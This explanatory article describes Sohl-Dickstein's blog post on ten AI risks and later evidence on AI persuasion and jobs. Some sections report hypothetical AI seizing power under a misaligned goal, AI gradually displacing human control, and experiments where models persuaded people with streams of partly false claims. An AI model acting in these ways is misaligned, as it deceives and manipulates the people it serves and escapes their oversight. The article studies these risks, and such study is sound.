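# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk"

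## What the post is and how it asks readers to weigh AI risks

*Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* is a blog post by the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, published on 10 September 2023. He lists ten ways artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm, including mass unemployment, autonomous weapons and harms nobody has thought of yet. For most of them, he suggests what technical people could do. The best-known scenario, in which a superhuman AI pursues the wrong goal, comes ninth. He considers it improbable but potentially severe.

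Sohl-Dickstein is best known as a co-inventor of diffusion models, the method behind many image generators. These models learn to remove noise from pictures a little at a time, so they can turn pure noise into a new picture. According to a 2023 biography on the website of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, he led a team in Google's Brain group, after a doctorate at a Berkeley centre for theoretical neuroscience in 2012. He still worked at Google when he wrote the post. By August 2025, when he gave the talk *Advice for a (young) investigator*, he had moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the post, he names the leaderships of Anthropic and of Alphabet, Google's parent, among the small groups whose quirks could matter far too much if they controlled the most advanced AI.

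Sohl-Dickstein describes his blog, where he later published *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals* (2024), as a home for ideas "too weird, incomplete, or off-topic" to become an academic paper. The September post fits that description. It is a nested outline with a warm-up on what AI can do and how to evaluate risk, followed by the ten entries and four parting thoughts. Many points are single sentences with no argument, and he says at the start that he is not the first to have any of these thoughts. He sees no fundamental barrier to machines doing whatever a group of humans can do, and he guesses that broadly human-level AI is more than four and less than forty years away, a range that begins in September 2027.

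### The scenario he argues against

Misalignment means an AI system acts in ways its makers or users did not intend. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human or human institution. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that never ends.

Put together, they give the scenario that worries many AI researchers. Sohl-Dickstein had laid it out in four steps six months earlier, in a March 2023 post called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*:

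1. Researchers build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. They, or the machines themselves, keep improving the design until it is superintelligent.
3. A superintelligent machine is extremely effective at achieving whatever goal it has.
4. If that goal differs even slightly from human values, disaster follows, because seizing power and resources is a useful early step towards almost any goal.

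In the standard example, a paperclip company tells such a machine to maximise production, and the machine overthrows governments and covers the Earth with paperclip factories.

In March, Sohl-Dickstein objected that each step rests on an untested assumption, and that the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single step. To use invented numbers, someone who gives each step an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones hold, ends up at 41% for the whole chain. A defender of the scenario could answer that 41% is still terrifying, and that disaster might come about another way if one step fails. Sohl-Dickstein finds each step plausible and thinks the whole scenario deserves careful thought, but he also thinks it is more popular than its plausibility warrants. He doubts the third step most, because he suspects that smarter systems become less consistent in what they pursue.

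Sohl-Dickstein's publications use the word "misalignment" in different senses, which can mislead readers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), on which he is the last author, defines misalignment risk as the danger that an AI pursues an unintended goal with superhuman competence. In March 2023 he also counted systems that pursue no consistent goal. So when he rates the superhuman version as unlikely, he still allows for AI that misbehaves in other ways.

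### Six catastrophes in a footnote

If the famous scenario gets too much attention, what should get more? Sohl-Dickstein first answered in a footnote to the March post, naming six other AI catastrophes that seemed to him "at least as plausible":

- A world war in which every side uses AI to aim weapons of mass destruction at the others' civilians, until nobody is left.
- Terrorists who develop such weapons with AI's help.
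- A powerful state that tells a superintelligent AI to make everyone in the world compliant, forever.
- Personalised entertainment so compelling that people stop eating and stop caring for their children.
- AI companies that outcompete humans at every paying task, so that people live on their savings for a while and then starve.
- One corporation that wins the race to advanced AI and leaves humanity's future to its executives' office politics.

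The AI in the third scenario is, in his words, "well-aligned". It does exactly what its owner asks, and that is the catastrophe. Solving the technical problem of misalignment would do nothing to prevent it, and perfect obedience would not help much against the war or the terrorists either. This is the strongest thing in the footnote, because it needs no estimate of how likely any of the six are. (A further footnote adds that utopias look plausible to him too, and that muddling through looks more plausible still.)

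The September list grew out of these six. Weapons, social control, manipulation, job loss and concentrated power all return as separate entries, mostly in milder form. For example, the displaced workers who die in the March version are instead unemployed in September, in a society in turmoil. The milder claims are easier to believe and check, and they shift the focus from the end of the world to the decades before it.

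### Seven fears and four criteria

Sohl-Dickstein opens the September post with his seven "top fears": targeted manipulation of people, autonomous weapons, massive job loss, surveillance and subjugation, widespread failure of the mechanisms that keep society working, extreme concentration of power, and loss of human control. Misaligned superintelligence is not on the list. He then writes that he expects AI to do far more good than harm, and near the end he lists some of the good: a tutor for every student, no more traffic accidents, cures for cancer and ageing, and food for the more than 700 million people who go hungry. He states this expectation as his outlook and doesn't argue for it, so the post gives a more pessimistic reader no reason to change their mind.

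Sohl-Dickstein proposes four criteria for choosing among risks. Probability is how likely the events leading to the harm are. Severity is how large the harm would be. Cascading consequences are the effects the harm would have on society's ability to handle later AI risks. Comparative advantage is the unusual leverage that a person's skills or resources give them over a particular risk.

Sohl-Dickstein offers no formula for combining these criteria and attaches no numbers to them. He expects people with different values to disagree about severity, and he is content with that, since different groups will then work on different dangers. He uses the criteria less in the rest of the post than their place near the top suggests. Among the later entries, only the one on misaligned superintelligence uses the words "probability" and "severity". He also considers a fifth factor, which effective altruists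 call neglectedness, though he doesn't name it. He sets aside the harms AI already causes, such as biased sentencing software, partly because other people are working on them.

AI-enabled surveillance shows how the criteria work in practice. The ratings that follow are an illustration and not Sohl-Dickstein's own.

The probability of mass surveillance looks high. Cameras, message logs and models that can read both already exist, and even a government with no authoritarian ambitions could combine them to catch drug dealers or track an epidemic. Severity depends heavily on who is judging. Someone who puts political liberty first may think total and permanent surveillance nearly as bad as extinction, while someone who lives with violent crime may welcome a mild version. The cascading consequences could make later risks larger or smaller. Citizens can hardly correct a government that sees every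 opposition movement as it forms, so its later mistakes about AI would tend to persist. Yet the same surveillance might catch a person using AI to design a pathogen. The first effect is probably larger, because a society that cannot change its rulers has no way to correct its other mistakes. As for comparative advantage, a specialist in privacy-preserving statistics could do a lot to reduce this risk, while a specialist in robot arms could do little and should probably focus on weapons instead.

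The third criterion, cascading consequences, doesn't apply to human extinction, because no one would be left to face later risks. It can therefore add weight only to harms that people survive. These harms come earlier and look smaller, and Sohl-Dickstein wants his technical colleagues to take them more seriously.

### Everything at once, and the early risks first

Sohl-Dickstein asks readers to picture variants of many of his fears about AI coming true "all at once", rather than treat scenarios such as AI takeover and job loss as alternatives, as people who argue about AI risk often do. AI is a general tool, so it will change many parts of society in the same years. He points to the idea of a polycrisis, in which several crises arrive together and make one another worse.

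Simple probability supports Sohl-Dickstein, at least on the claim that harms will overlap. If seven harms each had a 30% chance of happening and were independent (both assumptions are invented), the chance of at least two happening would be 67%. They would not be independent, since they share a cause. A shared cause makes the extremes more likely, so more of the possible futures contain hardly any of the harms and more contain nearly all of them. Sohl-Dickstein has the futures with nearly all of them in mind when he writes about social disruption, by which he means things like war, kidnapping, rampant addiction, and unreliable food, electricity and firefighting.

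Sohl-Dickstein thinks a society can avoid extinction and permanent dystopia only through a high level of cooperation, which the earlier harms damage. So even someone who believes that existential risks outweigh everything else has reason to work on the earlier harms.

The argument is good, but it relies on assumptions that Sohl-Dickstein doesn't defend. One is that the early harms arrive well before the later ones. If AI went from roughly human to vastly superhuman within a year or two, manipulation and unemployment would have little time to weaken society first. Another is that harm weakens the response to later harm, when a moderate disaster can also frighten governments into acting. The argument is also in tension with his view that misaligned superintelligence is a popular concern because it is the one AI risk that seems solvable by good research alone. If that impression is right, solving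 it depends less on a healthy, cooperative society than solving any other existential risk, so the argument from cooperation is weakest there. His best reply would be that a solution is useless until every leading developer adopts it, including those in a hurry, and that getting them to adopt it is a political problem.

### Why he wants experiments

In a parting thought, Sohl-Dickstein writes that most AI risk scenarios rest on elaborate verbal arguments, and that researchers are therefore "almost certainly" wrong about many of them without knowing it.

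In the March post, Sohl-Dickstein describes computational neuroscience around 2012, the field he trained in, as full of brilliant people with clever mathematics and contradictory theories of the brain. Many of the theories had to be wrong, but an experiment at the time might record only half a dozen of the brain's billions of neurons, too few to refute any theory. Anyone who combed through enough experiments could also find one that supported their favourite theory, so the disagreements were never settled. He thinks speculation about AI is in the same condition. People typically take a complex system, imagine that one part of it, usually intelligence, suddenly becomes infinite while the rest stays the same, and then reason in ordinary language about what would follow.

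Because nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, Sohl-Dickstein suggests looking for a part of the scenario that researchers can measure today or prove mathematically. For manipulation, he suggests measuring how a model's ability to influence a person grows with its size, its training and the amount of data it has about that person. For misaligned superintelligence, he had already asked colleagues in March to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence or by coherence. Trends in today's models may not hold for more capable ones, but such tests can at least expose a bad assumption.

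Most of the September post fails this standard. Sohl-Dickstein cites some studies, including one he worked on about image manipulations that sway human perception, but the ten entries consist mostly of the kind of verbal argument he warns about. They are still worth considering, but his low probability for misaligned superintelligence and his alarm about manipulation both start as the judgement of one well-placed expert and need checking.

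### How people received it

Sohl-Dickstein thanks twelve people by name for feedback on the ideas before publication. Two of them, Toby Shevlane and Sebastian Farquhar, were the first two names on a 2023 paper about testing AI models for extreme risks, so some of the feedback came from people who take catastrophe seriously. Two others, Meredith Ringel Morris and Noah Fiedel, were writing *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) with him the month the post came out. That paper's table of the risks that come with each level of AI autonomy includes targeted manipulation, mass job loss and concentration of power, which he also raises in the post. The paper doesn't cite the post, and the overlap may only reflect conversations between colleagues.

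Outside that circle, the September post has drawn almost no response. There is no known forum thread, published critique or outside citation devoted to it. The March post drew much more, including a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a constant subject, some notes on the Effective Altruism Forum and a mention on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. This is probably because the March post offered a surprising hypothesis with graphs, while the September post outlined ideas that Sohl-Dickstein himself called unoriginal, which gives critics little to respond to. The lack of response isn't evidence that readers agreed or disagreed with him.

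Sohl-Dickstein has linked back to the post at least once. Writing about fractals in February 2024, he said his recent AI projects might change the course of history for both "better and worse", and linked the quoted words to the post. When he, Hägele and colleagues wrote about how AI fails two years later, they cited the March post but not the September one.

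## The ten risks and the reasoning behind each

All but the first of the ten entries in the September post open with a flat prediction, such as "AI will lead to concentration of power", then give the steps that lead there and usually some remedies. Sohl-Dickstein has a background in machine learning, so most of his remedies are technical, even where he thinks the problem is mainly political. He asks people with other backgrounds to suggest other remedies.

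### Present-day harms and lost jobs

The first entry covers harms AI already causes: biased and toxic output, confident falsehoods, and recommendation systems that encourage addiction and radicalisation. Sohl-Dickstein names these, then moves on to future risks.

The second risk is that AI will do most of the jobs people do now, causing massive unemployment and, in turn, social disruption. Sohl-Dickstein doesn't know in what order the jobs will go. He writes that five years earlier he would have guessed that making pictures to order would be among the last tasks AI took over, but it was among the first. He expects many jobs to change before they disappear, as AI takes over parts of them.

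Sohl-Dickstein's main remedies are political, such as universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Researchers can also favour projects that help workers over projects that replace them, though he concedes that almost every project does a little of both. A basic income is meant to keep unemployment from causing disruption, not to reduce unemployment itself. It might work if the disruption comes from poverty, but less well if it comes from people having nothing to do and no bargaining power.

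### Manipulation, weapons and surveillance

Sohl-Dickstein begins his argument about manipulation with Twitter, where simple models keep him scrolling for hours just by choosing among existing posts. A future system could create text, sound and video for one person, based on what that person responded to before. He imagines a website where someone the visitor finds breathtakingly attractive recommends Coca-Cola. If whoever supplies such material can steer opinions, elections no longer show what voters think for themselves. He also expects many people to become addicted, and a class divide to form between those who can afford protection and those who can't.

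Sohl-Dickstein suggests laws and app-store rules against products that have abnormal effects on behaviour, though he admits that app stores have little incentive to ban addictive apps. He also proposes a protective filter, a model that rewrites incoming text or images to keep the information and remove the manipulation. But whoever runs the filter could use it to manipulate people, since everything they read would pass through it. He also wants researchers to study how optimised images and text change human behaviour, but advertisers would find those results useful too.

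Sohl-Dickstein makes two arguments about weapons. The first is about autonomous weapons, which fight without a human controller on the battlefield. They are hard to trace, so he expects more assassinations and invasions that nobody admits to. They also make war easier to accept at home, because a country that invades with robots loses no soldiers and none of its citizens see the atrocities. The second argument is that AI could help design biological, chemical and cyber weapons that are deadlier than those humans would design alone, and put them within reach of small groups. He wants researchers to think about violent uses before they start a project, and developers to build refusals into the whole training process rather than add them at the end. Refusals might stop a small group that depends on someone else's model, but they wouldn't stop a state that trains its own.

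He worries about commercial as well as political surveillance. An employer or job site that can predict everyone's behaviour may offer each person only a narrow range of jobs, leaving people less chance to move up or try something new. His remedies include giving American jobs to AI researchers from oppressive countries and finding patterns of behaviour that fool the monitoring software. He also suggests differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. A secret police force would not use it, but it could help with the governments he describes as drifting into surveillance for good reasons, because a health ministry can track an epidemic without knowing who is ill.

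### Why efficiency can make things worse

In the sixth entry, Sohl-Dickstein predicts that AI will break social institutions by making people better at what they already do. He had explained the reasoning in a November 2022 post, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*. He wrote that the idea underlies most of his fears about AI, and promised a later post on those fears.

The idea comes from overfitting, a standard problem in machine learning. Suppose a researcher wants a model that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs. She doesn't have those photographs yet, so she trains the model on a fixed collection and hopes that success there will carry over. Success on the collection is a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what she wants. At first the model learns what cats look like and improves on old and new photographs alike. Then it runs out of useful things to learn,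 and only its score on the collection keeps rising. With more training, it starts to fit coincidences in the collection, such as a sofa that appears behind several cats, and it gets worse on new photographs.

The point at which the real goal stops improving is an example of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in the 1970s when writing about monetary policy. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Sohl-Dickstein calls the final stage, in which the real goal declines, the strong version of Goodhart's law. He argues that people who pursue a proxy too efficiently often end up with less of the real goal, and that the result can be far worse "than if you had done nothing at all".

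Sohl-Dickstein illustrates one cause with a small experiment that fits three curves to the same ten points. A curve with four adjustable numbers is too simple to hit every point, so it passes smoothly near them. A curve with ten can barely hit them all, and only by swinging wildly in between, so its predictions for new points are terrible. A curve with 10,000 hits every point and stays smooth. The worst results come when a system is barely capable enough to achieve the proxy.

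He then applies this to society. When governments judge schools by test scores, the schools teach to the test. When universities pay a bonus for every publication, researchers publish incorrect papers and companies manufacture fake ones. Many institutions work only because people pursue such proxies fairly inefficiently, and AI will make people more efficient at nearly all of them within a short time. So he expects parts of society to break all at once and in unexpected ways.

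### The race to 270

Sohl-Dickstein's main example in the September post is the American presidential election. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and most of those votes go to whoever wins each state. The public wants a president who acts in its interest, and winning 270 votes is the proxy for that goal.

While campaigns are clumsy, candidates can't tell exactly which voters matter, so they do best by being capable and widely liked. As campaigns get better at finding votes, they run out of harmless ways to win them. Sohl-Dickstein says elections then favour candidates who lie, sabotage good policies because a rival proposed them, and damage the electoral system itself. AI could speed this up by, for example, testing thousands of versions of a promise on simulated voters in the few states that decide the result.

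An invented example shows how better selection can produce a worse president. Suppose a party can choose its candidate from 1,000 people, 50 of whom would do anything to win. If it picks at random, it has a 5% chance of choosing one of the 50. If it can only weed out the least electable half, the remaining field is more capable, but the 50 now make up 10% of it. If it can forecast well enough to find the single most electable person, and if ruthlessness wins more votes than ability among the most electable candidates, it will almost always choose one of the 50.

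The argument depends on that last "if", and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study when it holds mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error. In the election, *M* is the ability to win electoral votes, *G* is how well someone would govern, and *ξ* is everything else that wins or loses votes. They examine how *M* and *G* are related among the top scorers as selection gets stricter.

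The effect of stricter selection depends on how common very large errors are. If both the goal and the error follow a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that a high score is still a good sign even under very strict selection. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that a few candidates have enormous errors, stricter selection produces worse results on the goal.

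The difference can be very large. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, which is better than almost any measure in politics. With bell curves, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula implies that the measure stays useful even for selecting the top one in 50 billion. With thick-tailed errors, their rule of thumb is to select no less than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

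Even thick-tailed errors don't fully justify Sohl-Dickstein's claim. If the errors are unrelated to the goal, a candidate with an enormous error will govern, on average, as well as a person chosen at random. Ever stricter selection then returns the public to the result expected from a random choice, but doesn't push it any lower. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* makes the related point that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which pursuing a nearly correct proxy does worse than not optimising at all. For the goal to fall below its starting point, whatever scores well on the proxy must also damage the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the largest errors occur with the worst values of the goal, and the expected harm has no limit.

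The election plausibly meets this condition, since a talent for lying and sabotage wins votes and also makes for a bad president. Some of his other examples don't. In 2022 he listed access to nutrient-rich food as a proxy for a healthy population, with obesity as the result of pursuing it too well. He called his examples "possibly facile", and this one is, because populations with too much food are generally healthier than populations with too little. Obesity is a serious harm, but it lowers a population's health from its peak, generally without making it worse than it would be if food were scarce.

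### What could block it

The obvious remedy is a better proxy, such as school tests that cover a wider range of skills. Where nobody can find one, the 2022 post borrows ways of limiting optimisation from machine learning. One is to make extreme behaviour expensive, for example with a court fee that rises with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation files. Another is to add noise, for example by choosing the voting system at random on election day so that candidates can't tailor their campaigns to its quirks. A third is to restrict how much anyone can spend on optimising, as campaign finance limits do. Sohl-Dickstein says that not all of these are good ideas.

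Sohl-Dickstein calls early stopping the most effective tool in machine learning. The researcher keeps some photographs out of training, checks the model on them regularly, and stops training when its score on them starts to fall. This needs an independent measure of the goal, and elections don't have one. Nobody can observe how well a candidate would govern until they are in office, and by then the next campaign has usually begun. His suggested equivalent, a press blackout for 48 hours before the vote, limits campaigning but provides no way to detect when it has gone too far.

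The argument has two further gaps. The curve with 10,000 numbers did well, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that making models bigger works surprisingly well against overfitting. He still calls it a terrible idea to fix institutions by making them better at pursuing the wrong goals. He may be right, but he doesn't show that institutions resemble the ten-number curve more than the 10,000-number one. He also says little about AI making it easier to check things. Voters, journalists and auditors will also have AI, and if they get better at catching lies as fast as candidates get better at telling them, the proxy may improve.

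The argument is most convincing where an AI changes the people it is measuring. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommendation system whose suggestions altered its user's tastes, and they found the strong version of Goodhart's law even in that system. They conclude that testing such systems on fixed data can miss the problem. The simulation had only one user, so it shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that many institutions are about to fail together.

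### Too much control, or none

The seventh risk is concentration of power. AI may bring enormous wealth and power, and a small group that controls the most advanced systems could impose its interests on everyone else. Even if more people get access, large gaps could remain between those who have AI and those who don't.

Sohl-Dickstein offers three remedies and doubts all of them. Developers could release their models openly, but then anyone could misuse them, and he writes, "I have no idea if this is a good idea in general." They could make AI cheap enough for the whole world, but this would increase many of the other risks. Researchers could join responsible organisations, including new ones, so that no single company wins the race, but having more organisations with cutting-edge AI creates other dangers, and he doesn't say how to strike the balance.

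The eighth entry describes nearly the opposite danger, in which no human is in control. AI becomes better than people at making decisions, so people hand over more of them, until AIs run companies and government departments, negotiate trade agreements with one another and recommend prison sentences. Sohl-Dickstein isn't sure this would be bad, and thinks it could be good for humanity in many ways. But he would regret the loss of agency, and nobody could correct society if it then went wrong.

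He doesn't explain why people would keep handing over decisions once they saw where it was leading. Three months earlier, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) had suggested an answer in a story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI managers because they work well, and companies that insist on keeping humans can't compete on price. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they can mine, build and manufacture without any human input. By the time people realise that these companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for basic needs. The story is fictional, but the competitive pressure in it is familiar, and it makes the eighth entry more plausible and much darker.

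The same pressure weakens his proposal to legally require a human in the loop for many kinds of decision. He admits that such jobs may feel silly and that a country requiring them could fall behind economically. He also suggests making humans smarter and aligning AI with society's values rather than individuals' values. He implicitly admits that nobody has a list of universally accepted values by asking readers to write one as homework.

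### Superintelligence and the unknown

The ninth risk is misaligned superintelligence, the scenario Sohl-Dickstein had questioned in March. He gives it only a few lines and proposes no remedy, though value alignment, which he lists under the eighth risk, would be the natural one.

The tenth risk is harm that nobody has predicted, and Sohl-Dickstein's remedy is to prioritize finding such harms. This category includes harm to AIs themselves. People may decide that some AIs have moral standing, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. Any harms these AIs suffered would be unlike human ones and therefore hard to foresee. He doesn't believe that near-future systems will have significant moral standing.

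### The list as a classification

The list mixes different kinds of things. Unemployment is an outcome, efficiency is a cause, weapons are a tool, and the tenth entry is a reminder of what we don't know. The entries also overlap. An AI that designs a candidate's campaign and writes a different message for every voter belongs under manipulation, efficiency and loss of control. Misaligned superintelligence also belongs under efficiency, since the 2022 post lists the paperclip factory as an example of the strong version of Goodhart's law. The entries therefore can't be counted, or their probabilities added up, as separate dangers.

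Reducing one risk can also make another worse. Developers who release a model openly to spread power can no longer ensure that it refuses to help with weapons, because other people can retrain it. One of the 2022 post's ideas for preventing overfitting is to abolish privacy so that everyone can trust everyone else. This would address the sixth risk by bringing about the fifth, and Sohl-Dickstein himself calls the result dystopian.

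Critch and Russell avoid overlap by asking who is accountable. They use a series of yes-or-no questions to sort every large-scale harm into one of six types. The first is harm for which no single group is responsible. When one group is responsible, the harm may come from AI whose impact was bigger than its makers expected, from AI whose impact was worse than they expected, or from makers who knew of the danger and didn't care. The last two types are deliberate harm by criminals and by states. This helps regulators, because careless companies and hostile states need different responses. It also splits up risks that Sohl-Dickstein keeps together, such as manipulation, which could be an accident, a business model or a weapon.

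*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database built at MIT and the University of Queensland, offers a much larger comparison. The 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, grouped into 24 subdomains. The table matches Sohl-Dickstein's ten risks to both systems. The matches are approximate, and neither group of researchers classified the post.

| Entry in the post | Likely type in Critch and Russell | Closest subdomain in the MIT repository |
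|---|---|---|
| Present-day harms | Worse than expected, or indifference | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; false information |
| Job loss | No single group responsible | Inequality and decline in employment quality |
| Manipulation | Indifference, criminals or states | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Weapons and violence | Criminals or states | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
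| Surveillance | States, or indifference | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |
| Failure through efficiency | No single group responsible | None |
| Concentration of power | Indifference | Power centralisation |
| Gradual loss of control | No single group responsible | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Worse than expected | AI pursuing its own goals |
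| Unexpected harms | Bigger or worse than expected | AI welfare and rights, for harm to AIs |

The repository doesn't include the post. It does include *TASRA*, the first of its 74 documents, and the paper on extreme risks by Shevlane, Farquhar and others. Sohl-Dickstein thanked both Shevlane and Farquhar. The post's absence doesn't reflect on its quality, because Slattery and colleagues excluded commentaries and collected only articles, preprints, conference papers and reports.

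By a rough count, the post touches twelve of the 24 subdomains, while the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues did include cover eight on average. It leaves out environmental damage and dangers from many AIs interacting. But it mentions harm to AIs, which only 3% of the frameworks do, and its efficiency argument has no subdomain of its own. Slattery and colleagues say they couldn't record how likely or severe each risk is, or how the risks affect one another, so researchers will need other data to test Sohl-Dickstein's prediction that many harms will arrive together and make each other worse.

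## What later evidence shows about manipulation, jobs and concentrated power

Since 2023, evidence has appeared on three of the ten entries. Researchers have run large experiments on manipulation, the American government counts jobs every month, and one of the companies Sohl-Dickstein worried about has disclosed who controls its votes.

### A nudge from altered pictures

On manipulation, Sohl-Dickstein cites a study he worked on himself, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). It used adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a picture's pixels calculated to make an image-recognition network mistake, for example, an elephant for a clock. People who notice the changes usually take them for noise. The researchers wanted to know whether the changes influence people anyway.

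In the first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes when the perturbation was designed to suggest the wrong label than when the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down. But the perturbations were fairly large, and might have caused mistakes just by hiding useful parts of the picture.

Three more experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used smaller changes and no time limit. In one, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, such as a picture of an omelette. The researchers had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. With the smallest change, two brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that wasn't used to make the pictures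 gave it 85.3% of the time.

The effect is real but tiny, and it appeared only because the question gave people no other basis for an answer. When the researchers instead asked what a picture showed, people made few mistakes, even with changes eight times as large. The study shows that a machine can find influences on perception that people would dismiss as noise. It can't show that these influences persuade anyone, because the experiments didn't measure opinions or behaviour outside the task. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether such changes to a picture could make a politician look more trustworthy.

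### What makes a model persuasive

Sohl-Dickstein asked for measurements of influence known as scaling laws. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led much of the work that comes closest to providing them.

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), later published in *PNAS*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 25,982 Americans for their views on political issues, some of them after reading a short message written by one of 24 language models. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. The fitted curve implies that each tenfold increase in model size would add about 2.9 points. Future gains may be smaller, because the larger models did better mainly by writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did perfectly.

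A single message is a weak test of how persuasive a conversational model can be. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated how much different changes to the set-up added to that effect.

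| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power used in the initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, added to open models | 2.32 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

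Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. One change to it increased persuasion by more than the 3.19 points the researchers expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Picking the best draft also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so persuasive AI isn't limited to those who can afford the largest model.

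Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### Does knowing the person help?

The small figure for personal information goes against Sohl-Dickstein's main expectation, that media made for one person would be especially powerful.

Other results look more favourable to him. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 900-person experiment by Salvi and others in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat generic ones in one study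 but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that such findings conflict because researchers personalise in different ways.

The evidence so far suggests that a little personal data makes models slightly more persuasive, but it doesn't settle what much more data would do. In the *Science* experiments, the models were given at most a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party, which is far less than years of browsing history. The experiments also used text, while Sohl-Dickstein imagined sound and video as well. To find the scaling law he wanted for personal data, researchers would have to vary the amount from a few facts to something like a full online history.

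### Better than the experts, for a while

Sohl-Dickstein was more accurate about how powerful AI persuasion would become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

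Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but the AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. Its advantage seems to come from how many claims it can make, true or not, and the people it talked to were largely unable to tell which were false.

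Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but nobody knows what daily conversations over several years would do.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with real campaign advertising in experiments with 19,145 people. Support for making illegal immigrants eligible for cheaper college tuition rose by 20.3 points after a chat with a model and by 13.5 after a campaign video. Telling a model to use information in its arguments made the Claude models more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, which is a problem for the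 idea that facts are what persuade people.

### Opinions and actions

Sohl-Dickstein worried about AI influencing people's behaviour as well as their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed the most minds weren't the ones that won the most signatures. Arguing from information, for example, was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but won signatures mostly from people who already agreed.

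A scaling law for opinions may therefore not predict much about behaviour. The actions measured also took little effort, and the researchers had paid participants for their attention. Outside a survey, the main difficulty may be getting people to spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot. That makes Sohl-Dickstein's separate fear of addictive media more important, because an app that people can't put down would give a persuader their attention. None of these experiments tested such an app.

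The results also weaken the case for his protective filter, which is meant to leave a message's information intact. If a long stream of factual-sounding claims is what changes people's minds, the filter would let most of the persuasion through. To block it, the filter would also have to check facts and leave out some true ones.

### Jobs

Sohl-Dickstein did not say when he expected AI to cause "massive unemployment". Before that can happen, employers have to adopt AI and the tasks within jobs have to change, and neither necessarily reduces employment.

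Canvassing illustrates the difference between AI's adoption, its performance on tasks and its effect on jobs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. They also had AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7. The experiment can't show whether a charity would respond by dismissing its fundraisers or by moving them to doorsteps and phone calls, which it didn't test.

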